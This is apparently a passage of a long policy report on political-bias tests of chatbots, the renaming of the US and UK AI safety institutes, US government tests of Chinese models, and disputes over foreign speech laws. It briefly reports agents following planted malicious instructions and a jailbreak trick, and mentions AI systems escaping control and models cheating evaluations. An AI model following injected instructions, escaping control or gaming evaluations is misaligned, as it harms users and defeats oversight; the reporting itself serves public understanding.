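Much of Grok's preference seems to have come from its web search results. According to Bot Mutiny, these included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in a smaller test without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT.

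The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer Convovo's question. The test used the interface that developers build on, so its results matter mainly for other companies' products. It also required the models to choose, as did the chatbot rankings of presidents that Missouri's attorney general complained about in 2025.

### Why the results disagree

Four models were in both the Post's test and Phan and colleagues' test, so comparing the two tests can show how much the results depend on the method.

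| Model | Only left-leaning arguments, Post test (The Decoder) | Sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness consistency (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% |

Gemini looks almost perfectly balanced in the Post's test, but it is barely ahead of GPT-5.5 on sentiment consistency. Grok is the second most balanced of the four by the Post's measure and the least consistent by the other. The two tests measure different behavior. A model can answer a question about the death penalty by surveying the arguments, which Gemini does well. A request to attack one religion calls for only one side, so the model has to show balance by attacking the other religion just as hard. Sentiment consistency also doesn't record which side benefits,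 so a model with strong quirks in both directions can score badly without leaning overall.

Results also depend on whether a model uses search and which version is tested. OpenAI left search out of its evaluation, while in Convovo's it may have determined most of Grok's answers. The Stanford raters found DeepSeek's models indistinguishable from neutral in 2025. A year later the Post, using the same questions, found DeepSeek's new model one-sided in 70% of its answers. The difference may be due partly to a change in the model and partly to the 30-word limit.

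A company can therefore find a respectable test that makes its model look good. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their own tests in the months after Trump's order on neutrality in federal purchasing, and both reported good results. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it hadn't been clear how companies could comply with the order. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* similarly says the administration gave no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias.

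Still, in the American results, most models lean left when researchers ask about policy without revealing the user's politics. The size of the lean varies a great deal.

### Where the lean comes from

Part of the slant probably comes from the training data. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Ceron and colleagues, who ran a classifier over the political content of models' training texts and found that most of it leaned left. That result depends on how the classifier defines left and right, but a model could pick up a lean this way without anyone deciding that it should.

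Mind Matters (2024) reports that the researcher David Rozado used later training to shift a model to a chosen political position, with only modest computing power and little customised data. A company could therefore slant a model on purpose, or easily do so by accident through the tastes of the people who rate its answers. It is hard to tell how much of the lean was there before this training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that models without it tend not to follow instructions, which makes them difficult to question.

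Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. That may reflect more careful refinement by the big American companies, but the two groups also differ in other ways, including size and country of origin, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) studied seven leading models and described the causes of the models' liberal orientation as unclear.

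The strongest evidence against deliberate leftward slant comes from products whose owners wanted the opposite. The right-wing site Gab says it built its model, Arya, on "conservative principles", but in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok 4.3 also leaned left more often than right, despite Musk's campaign against "woke" AI. If these companies couldn't remove the lean, finding it in ChatGPT doesn't prove that OpenAI put it there. The other large developers also say they want neutrality. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits that include answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Such statements are easy to make, but they are consistent with the evidence from Gab and Grok.

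Most signs of deliberate slant involve a slant to the right. Grok's answers on transgender rights were exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public views, and The Decoder infers that someone intervened on that topic. Convovo's researchers also noticed extra instructions hidden from the user in some of Grok's requests, though such instructions are common and need not be political. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

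None of these studies contains evidence that a government asked for a left-leaning answer. Such evidence would have to come from letters, emails or witnesses, not from a test of outputs. The clearest documented government request about slant is the one for neutrality in Trump's order. The order may have encouraged companies to publish more tests. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as emphasising its neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, five months before the order.

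### Does neutrality cost accuracy?

On questions of value, neutrality probably does little harm. When the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words like "complex" and "balance", and people rated them as less biased and of higher quality. On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer was more informative and more balanced than an Alibaba model's answer. The Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided, while the Alibaba model called for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

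Neutral answers don't have to be evasive. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 500 prompts for each of their two measures. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, ahead of every leading model they tested. But an AI judge decided what counted as helpful, and two essays can be equally persuasive even if both rely on bad evidence.

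A model that has learned to present two sides may wrongly do so on questions that have a factual answer, such as whether vaccines are safe or who won an election. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. That question is more about principle than fact, and some readers would want to hear the argument, but the answer shows the same habit of presenting two sides. The Decoder objects that on some of the Post's topics a conservative answer would conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

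Hall told Harrison that some facts and principles may have to outweigh how slanted an answer seems, and that he and his colleagues planned to test questions where the facts are clear. A useful test would include both those questions and contested ones, and score them separately. It would give credit for balance on the death penalty and for a plain answer on who won the 2020 presidential election, so a developer that trained only for balance would do well only on the contested questions.

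## The renaming of the US and UK AI safety institutes

Companies, newspapers and academics ran the tests for slant in American chatbots. Since 2025 the US government has also tested models for political content, but only Chinese ones. It assigned this testing to the former AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration had just renamed while complaining about censorship. Britain had renamed its own institute four months earlier and told it not to work on bias or free speech.

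### The American institute before its new name

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The institute, part of NIST, tested new models under its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote guidance for developers. Its draft guidelines of early 2025 covered child sexual abuse material as well as biological weapons, according to TechYes.

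Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early February. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) gives no reason for her departure. Days later, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was about to fire all its probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, and that the institute would be "gutted".

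The firings turned out to be smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, and Axios (2025) found that 42 of them worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies and that none were technical staff. A body that tests AI models depends on a few skilled staff, and that round of cuts seems to have spared them.

At about the same time, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the members of the institute's consortium. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members. NIST asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped a passage on tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

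Biometric Update described the agreement as an instruction to remove the three terms from scientists' objectives, which is stronger than changing a list of skills. A partner could still study fairness under the new list, but would have less reason to expect NIST to want the results. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach the government's own scientists too.

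Of the administration's changes to the institute, these edits responded most directly to the accusation of censorship. Labelling synthetic content was the institute's work most closely related to the earlier disputes over political posts. But "AI safety" also covers dangerous capabilities and "AI fairness" also covers measurable errors, and the accusation of censorship is no reason to stop work on either.

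### Lutnick's statement

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" but gave no example (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The institute had issued no regulations, and Jordan's staff had identified no case in which it had asked a company to change a lawful answer.

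Lutnick then gave CAISI six tasks:

- help write security guidelines and voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security;
- compare American AI with that of adversaries, and track foreign adoption and competition;
- look for security flaws, hidden behaviour and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on testing;
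- represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Lutnick had called national security a guise, but he assigned CAISI mostly national security work. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 model for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks in December 2024. FedScoop concluded that CAISI's main role was "more or less the same".

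Carvao (2025) disagreed, arguing that the new name marked a shift in priority from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The last of the six tasks, opposing foreign regulation, supports this view because it is a trade negotiator's job and has little to do with testing. So does a March 2026 presentation in which NIST listed CAISI's focus areas as the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST did not list tests for biological or chemical weapons, although CAISI was still responsible for those tests.

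Deregulation and competition with China therefore explain more of the June changes than the censorship charge does. Lutnick accused the old institute of censorship, but he named no subject that CAISI had to stop studying. He also seems to have wanted to keep the institute's scientists. Fortune (2025) reported that he had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing in January.

The AI companies had already adopted the new vocabulary by March 2025, when they sent the White House their suggestions for the AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found the word "safety" once each in the submissions from OpenAI and Google, which ran to more than a dozen pages, and nowhere in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in the institute's name. It argued instead that the government needed to test models quickly for national security reasons, and pointed out that the Chinese model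 DeepSeek R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was asking for much the same tests, described in terms the new administration could accept.

### Britain's exclusion of bias and free speech

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also got a team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Fortune reported the institute would no longer work on the spread of disinformation by AI.

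British ministers did not accuse the institute of censorship, but they answered that charge more clearly than Lutnick did in his statement. They named the subjects they were excluding from the institute's work, so critics can check whether it keeps to the exclusion. Ministers had two plausible motives besides avoiding the charge. Fraud and AI-made abuse images were problems for the police regardless of American politics. Ministers may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, since Britain, like the United States, had just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. This second motive is a reasonable guess, based mainly on the timing.

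A government testing office loses little by excluding freedom of speech, since it has no special competence there. But "bias", the other excluded subject, also covers measurable errors, such as a program that wrongly flags disabled people for benefit fraud more often than other people. Other public bodies can investigate such a program, but they may lack the institute's technical staff and its access to models.

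### Which work ended and which continued

The American body's work changed as follows between its last months under Biden and the end of 2026.

| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry | Tests of new models; draft guidance on misuse | Continued |
| Attacks that hijack AI agents | Early research | Continued, including tests of Chinese models |
| Fairness and "responsible AI" | Skills expected of consortium members | Dropped from the members' agreement in March 2025 |
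| Labelling and tracing synthetic content | In the members' agreement | Dropped from the agreement |
| Political narratives in Chinese models | No published tests | Added in 2025 |
| Adoption of American AI and competition with China | Not a main task | Added in 2025 |

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute dropped the word. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and gave it six task groups. NIST said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, so that work must have lapsed, even though Lutnick had listed both subjects among CAISI's priorities.

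Another of the groups will work with IARPA, the research agency for the American intelligence services, on "scalable solutions to misinformation" and other faults of language models. Ten months earlier, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. NIST evidently still found the word useful for describing errors that could mislead intelligence analysts. The group is meant to let those analysts rely on language models, which has little to do with policing what citizens post.

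The public terms for joining, which NIST updated in October 2026, list eleven areas in which it seeks expertise, from security vulnerabilities to psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits). The list doesn't include safety or fairness. The terms also omit the 2025 request about ideological bias. That request, the most political addition, may therefore have been temporary, though the full agreement that members sign could still contain it.

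The international network of institutes that met in San Francisco in 2024 has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications.

### Testing Chinese models for state narratives

The tests of political content began before the Action Plan. On 10 July 2025, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* described a government memo about them. The State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Chinese Communist Party (CCP) positions. Under the Action Plan, released two weeks later, CAISI was to study leading Chinese models and publish the results.

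CAISI published its first results on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks tested ability or security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, that DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

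For the political part, CAISI used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI checked the answers against a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. Its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, defines the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points that a model's answers agree with. For example, if the list contains four official claims about why the army cleared Tiananmen Square in 1989, a model that repeats one of them scores 25% on that question. CAISI averages these scores over all the questions.

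Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. NIST's headline figure was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models, which is a real difference, but the rates were low. In December, CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so an American using it in English would see the Chinese government's line much less often than someone using it in Chinese. CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi, so these scores can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's from September.

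CAISI calls a high score a sign of censorship, but repeating a talking point is a different fault from refusing to answer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with influence campaigns, found a clear example of refusal in Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. It was 64 percentage points less willing to help with claims critical of China than with harmless ones. Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of 200 requests involving the critical claims before the model could answer. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, which is a good way to test the models themselves but can't detect a filter on the company's servers.

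Outside researchers have confirmed part of the finding about DeepSeek by a different method. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far a model's answers departed from those of other models, instead of using a list of false claims. DeepSeek-R1 departed significantly from the rest on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China but not on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, which suggests that the cause was specific to China. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such departure on the Chinese questions, so buyers can't assume that every version of a model behaves alike. The researchers note that most of their comparison models were Western, and that Asian ones might have given a different result.

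CAISI's test is a judgement of content. Government employees decided which statements about history and foreign policy were misleading, then scored models on whether they agreed with those statements. The procedure resembles WiseDex, the University of Michigan tool that Jim Jordan attacked in 2024, because both start from a list of claims that someone has already judged false.

The defence of CAISI is that it stopped nobody from speaking. It published scores, and Americans could still use DeepSeek. Chinese rules also require public chatbots to uphold the state's socialist values, so a government had told these companies what their models should say. Jordan's staff alleged that Biden's officials had done something similar but did not find the evidence, and CAISI was helping to expose a clear case. Many of the questions presumably also have factual answers.

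CAISI's tests do not remove anyone's speech, which is a sound but limited defence of them. People who accept it should also accept it for the passages on misinformation in NIST's Generative AI Profile, which did not remove anyone's speech either. Governments also disagree on some of the subjects CAISI tests, particularly in foreign relations, and American officials have an interest in calling the Chinese position misleading. Lutnick used the September results to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of agent security would remain more credible after that kind of promotion, because another laboratory can repeat it without first agreeing on which claims are false.

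CAISI could also use the method on American models. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate models for USAi, the service through which federal agencies try out AI systems. Federal buyers must apply the 2025 rule against ideological bias. If they asked CAISI to score American models on abortion or immigration, it would already know how to build the test. There is no sign that CAISI has scored American models this way.

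The political scores also became less prominent. NIST's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 reports results on cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's summer assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, covers capabilities, agent security and safeguards but has no section on state narratives. In the April evaluation, NIST also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. That finding was unwelcome to anyone promoting American AI, so it is some evidence of the staff's independence.

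### The agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in force, but the two companies had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. CAISI now had access to the unreleased models of five large developers, up from two under Biden.

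xAI's signature is the most interesting of the five, because Elon Musk's company had never joined the voluntary commitments of the Biden White House. A body that Lutnick had publicly cleared of "censorship" was presumably easier for Musk to deal with. But Axios reported the agreements a day after news that the administration was considering more oversight, including clearance of new models before release, and a company may prefer to volunteer before it has to comply. Jordan's staff had made that very argument about the 2024 agreements. By their reasoning the new ones were at least as coercive, and they gave officials the same early access.

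By late 2026, NIST had published at least five assessments of Chinese models, two each for DeepSeek and Z.ai and one for Moonshot. The public has learned much less about what CAISI found in unreleased American models. Companies are more likely to open their systems to a tester that keeps their secrets, but outsiders then can't check whether the tester asked for changes to lawful answers or missed something dangerous.

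The centre also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the job in April 2026 and held it for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

By October the administration had renamed the body again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The six tasks from June 2025 are almost unchanged on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

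In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who would not give their names, reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked by officials to report informally to a White House office. The article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also said the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The pause must have been partial or have ended, because NIST's own list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027. In late October Scale AI also released DualChem, a test of chemical risk and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

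### Survival and its price

Supporters of the narrower remit can point out that the American institute survived an administration that had revoked the policy behind it. Its technical staff escaped the first firings, and more developers now give it access. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. A Republican would be unlikely to sponsor such a bill for an office that also advised companies on misinformation.

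But the remit may deserve less credit than this suggests. Models became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026, which gave any government a reason to want tests, whatever it called the testing office. The old institute's published tests were already about dangerous capabilities, so its narrow focus had not protected it from political attack. The change of name and Lutnick's approval probably mattered more than dropping any particular subject.

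A narrow remit also did not make the centre more independent. A president who distrusts a testing office can dismiss its director or have its staff report to his own aides without citing speech as a reason. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Britain narrowed its institute's remit more explicitly but kept funding it, so the American body's weakness has other causes. Obernolte's bill might help with some of them, since a secretary can change the name and tasks of a body that exists only by a secretary's decision.

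The amount of useful work lost is harder to estimate. The institute had published little on fairness, and NIST does other work on bias outside it, so the clearest losses are research that consortium members might have done and tools for labelling synthetic content. Those tools would have helped banks detect cloned voices as well as helping platforms check videos of candidates. The government could have kept them and barred the institute from assessing whether anyone's opinion was true.

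The word "demonstrable" in Lutnick's instructions may be the more harmful change. Tests of whether a model helps with chemical weapons easily meet that standard, since everyone knows what a chemical weapon is. The risk that a model will escape its developer's control was much harder to demonstrate in June 2025, and Lutnick didn't mention it. By September 2026, there had been enough reports of AI systems escaping control that Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The centre has since done some work related to this risk, with a research post on models that cheat in evaluations and a document on preparing for incidents during training. Free-speech critics had never objected to that work, and it would have been more useful a year earlier.

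## Foreign speech rules, subpoenas and visa bans

When Howard Lutnick renamed the American testing centre in June 2025, he made opposing burdensome AI regulation by foreign governments one of its tasks. Two other parts of the US government were already fighting foreign rules on speech. Jim Jordan's committee had subpoenaed technology companies in February about their dealings with foreign regulators, and in late May the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners who "censor" Americans. Both campaigns began with social media, but the committee later subpoenaed OpenAI, and the visa policy later covered a kind of job that every large AI company has.

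### One rulebook for every country

*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), by Jordan's staff on the House Judiciary Committee, argues that a European law can affect someone posting from Ohio, even though it doesn't bind them, because most large platforms have a single set of rules for all their users. If a regulator in Brussels gets such a platform to tighten its rules, posts in Ohio are removed too. The report argues that platforms have little choice about this. To apply different rules in each country, they would have to store every user's location, which users could disguise with a virtual private network, and the cost would be immense.

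The best evidence for this comes from TikTok. In 2023 the company began rewriting its worldwide rules, and an internal summary described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA)", the European Union's law on online platforms. The new rules restricted "marginalizing speech", "media presented out of context" and misinformation that "undermines public trust". Those terms could cover a good deal of lawful American political argument. The staff conclude that TikTok "systematically censored true information", but the rule change can't prove that because it doesn't show which posts TikTok then removed.

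The committee also obtained internal emails of a kind it lacked in its case about American AI policy. Google employees wrote that companies didn't "really have a choice" about joining the EU's voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation. In late 2022, officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked platforms to explain in writing why an American documentary about vaccines was still available. YouTube answered that it had removed the film.

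Some of the staff's other examples are weaker. They list "populist rhetoric" and "political satire" among the subjects of a 2023 EU handbook for moderators, but according to its title, the handbook covers only borderline content "in relation to violent extremism". They also quote the Commission as recommending "continuous review of [global] community guidelines", but they added the word "global" themselves.

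Brazil is a simpler case. According to the House Judiciary Committee, a Brazilian judge ordered platforms to remove posts by people living in the United States, then fined X and Rumble and ordered them to stop operating in Brazil when they did not fully comply. Critics can object to those orders without arguing that one country's rules end up applying worldwide.

Platforms can vary what they show by country. X hides some posts only in the country whose law forbids them, and YouTube does the same with videos. The committee's argument therefore applies mainly to the platforms' own rules, which they usually apply everywhere, and much less to orders to remove illegal content.

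### How three laws reach chatbots

The DSA regulates services that carry other people's content, so it applies to a chatbot mainly when the chatbot is part of such a service. Grok is part of X, and Google puts AI answers in its search results, so both are subject to the DSA's duties for very large platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has formally designated. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million European users of ChatGPT's search feature.

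The EU's AI Act applies to models directly. A company must tell people when they are talking to a machine, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice that most large developers signed in 2025 lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. American officials want tests for most of the same dangers. Manipulation is the risk most closely tied to speech, because someone has to decide when persuasion becomes harmful.

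Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and sites that publish pornography. It applies to a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its pictures with other people. It mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot that only answers one person from its own training, but in February 2026 the government said it would close that gap for illegal content. The Act requires companies to deal with illegal material and protect children, but it doesn't generally require them to remove lawful posts that adults read.

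The best-known use of these laws against a chatbot had little to do with politics. In January 2026 the Commission and Ofcom, the British regulator, each opened an investigation of X after users used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. An act that President Trump signed in May 2025 also restricts such images in the United States.

### A duty to reduce risks to elections

The DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks is a good test of the committee's claim. The largest services must assess each year whether they could harm elections or public debate, then take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find, with regard for freedom of expression. Services that fail to do so can be fined up to six per cent of their worldwide revenue. In an earlier House Judiciary Committee report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), Jordan's staff had accused the EU of using the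 DSA to compel censorship around the world.

Suppose the duty applies to a chatbot, and before a Polish election its developer finds two faults. The chatbot sometimes gives the wrong voting date, and it repeats an unproven story about migrants and crime. The developer could respond in several ways:

- It could show users in Poland a link to the electoral commission, which no American would notice.
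- It could add a standing instruction to treat such stories cautiously. That is a few lines of text, which the developer could apply only in the EU or everywhere.
- It could retrain the model to avoid such stories. Every user would then get the changed model, because a separate European one would be expensive.

The law doesn't require any of the three. Whether an American is affected depends on which one the company chooses, and for the first two, varying a chatbot by country costs less than running several sets of moderation rules. So the committee's claim is weaker for a chatbot's instructions than it was for TikTok's guidelines, but stronger for its training. A user in Ohio would also have no way of noticing a change in training.

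The duty is vague about what counts as harm to public debate, a fault critics also found in NIST's guidance. The objection is stronger here because violations can bring a large fine. The White House budget office already lets federal agencies ask vendors which changes they made to comply with another government's rules, and it would help if developers published that list.

To prove the claim about chatbots, the committee would need a record of a company changing its chatbot's answers to Americans because of a foreign rule. Its 2026 report leads with examples about posts and videos. The committee sought records about AI in November 2025.

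### The subpoena to OpenAI and the letters of March 2026

Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI on 5 November 2025. He had sent similar demands to eight companies in February and to Reddit in April. According to Brussels Signal's *‘Regulatory imperialism’* (2025), he asked for communications with foreign governments about OpenAI's "compliance with foreign censorship laws". Bloomberg's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that his letter named the EU, Britain and Brazil and repeated the argument that company policies are "generally global in scope".

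Jordan's subpoena to OpenAI was binding, unlike the letters he sent to sixteen AI companies in March 2025, and it concerned foreign officials instead of the Biden administration. He justified it partly by citing ChatGPT's status in Europe. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) describes ChatGPT as "considered" a very large online platform under the DSA, but the Commission was then still deciding whether to designate it as one.

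On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, without issuing new subpoenas. In the letter to TikTok, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) reminds the company that its 2025 subpoena is "continuing in nature", so it also covers messages sent after it was issued. Jordan wrote because the press had reported that Commission staff had moved from email to an encrypted app and set their messages to delete automatically. He told TikTok to preserve and hand over those messages, along with its own internal discussions of them. The committee's announcement describes all ten letters in the same terms.

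xAI was probably on the list because of X. The committee had subpoenaed X in February 2025, a month before xAI bought it, and its February 2026 list of subpoenas names X and not xAI. The letter is therefore poor evidence that the committee had opened an inquiry into Grok.

The House Judiciary Committee reported in March 2026 that companies had handed over thousands of documents in response to its subpoenas, and its February report relies on them. Some companies may have been glad to comply, since the committee says a subpoena lets them disclose records "without interference by foreign governments". But the committee has not announced any finding from OpenAI's records. Its list of letters, which runs to late July 2026, shows nothing further to OpenAI or xAI on the subject, though the list is incomplete because it also omits the November subpoena. House subpoenas lapse with the Congress that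 issued them, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The demand could also affect safety work. Its wording covers "foreign censorship laws" and "other government-initiated efforts". An OpenAI lawyer would have to decide whether that includes a report to the EU about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The better reading is that it doesn't, because such a report has nothing to do with censorship. A European official might still be less frank with the company if a congressional committee could later read the exchange.

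### Visa refusals for "censorship"

Secretary of State Marco Rubio based the visa policy on an immigration law provision that lets him exclude a foreigner whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". A parallel provision lets him have a foreigner already living in the country deported. Neither normally permits action over beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. To make an exception, the secretary must personally determine that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake and, in exclusion cases, notify four congressional committees.

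The policy Rubio announced on 28 May 2025 was fairly narrow as written. An internal memo applied it to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship of protected expression in the United States, and to their immediate families. Most of the memo's examples were acts only a government can carry out, such as threatening arrests or fining platforms. In July the State Department used the policy against a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, several of his colleagues and members of their families.

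The visa restrictions became much broader in December. A cable of 2 December told consular officers to check applicants for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, officers were to read the résumés and LinkedIn profiles of applicants and of relatives travelling with them, looking for work in fields such as misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. NPR also obtained the cable, and Michigan Public published its report as *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025). If officers found evidence that an applicant had been complicit in censorship, they were to seek a finding that the person was ineligible.

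Three days later the Commission fined X about $140 million, its first fine under the DSA. The violations concerned transparency rules, not a failure to remove posts, but Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, who in August 2024 had warned Elon Musk of penalties under European law shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X;
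- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research on hate and disinformation and presses advertisers and platforms to act on it;
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German organisation that helps targets of online abuse get it removed.

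The case against Breton is the strongest because he held public office and threatened a platform over an American political interview. The Commission said it had not approved his letter, and he resigned a month later. The other four could publish, complain and persuade, but they had no power to punish anyone, and the companies decided what to do.

### The court challenges

Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident living in New York with his American wife and child. He sued on 24 December, and the next day a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports his argument that the government was using immigration law to punish him for research and advocacy.

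The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the policy as a whole in March 2026. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 14 July that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, and he suspended it while the case continued (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, 2026).

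The government argued that the visa policy and the decision to deport Ahmed were separate. Boasberg rejected this because State Department memos had linked the deportation to the May policy. He then found that the policy discriminated by viewpoint, since a foreigner who called for less moderation faced no comparable risk.

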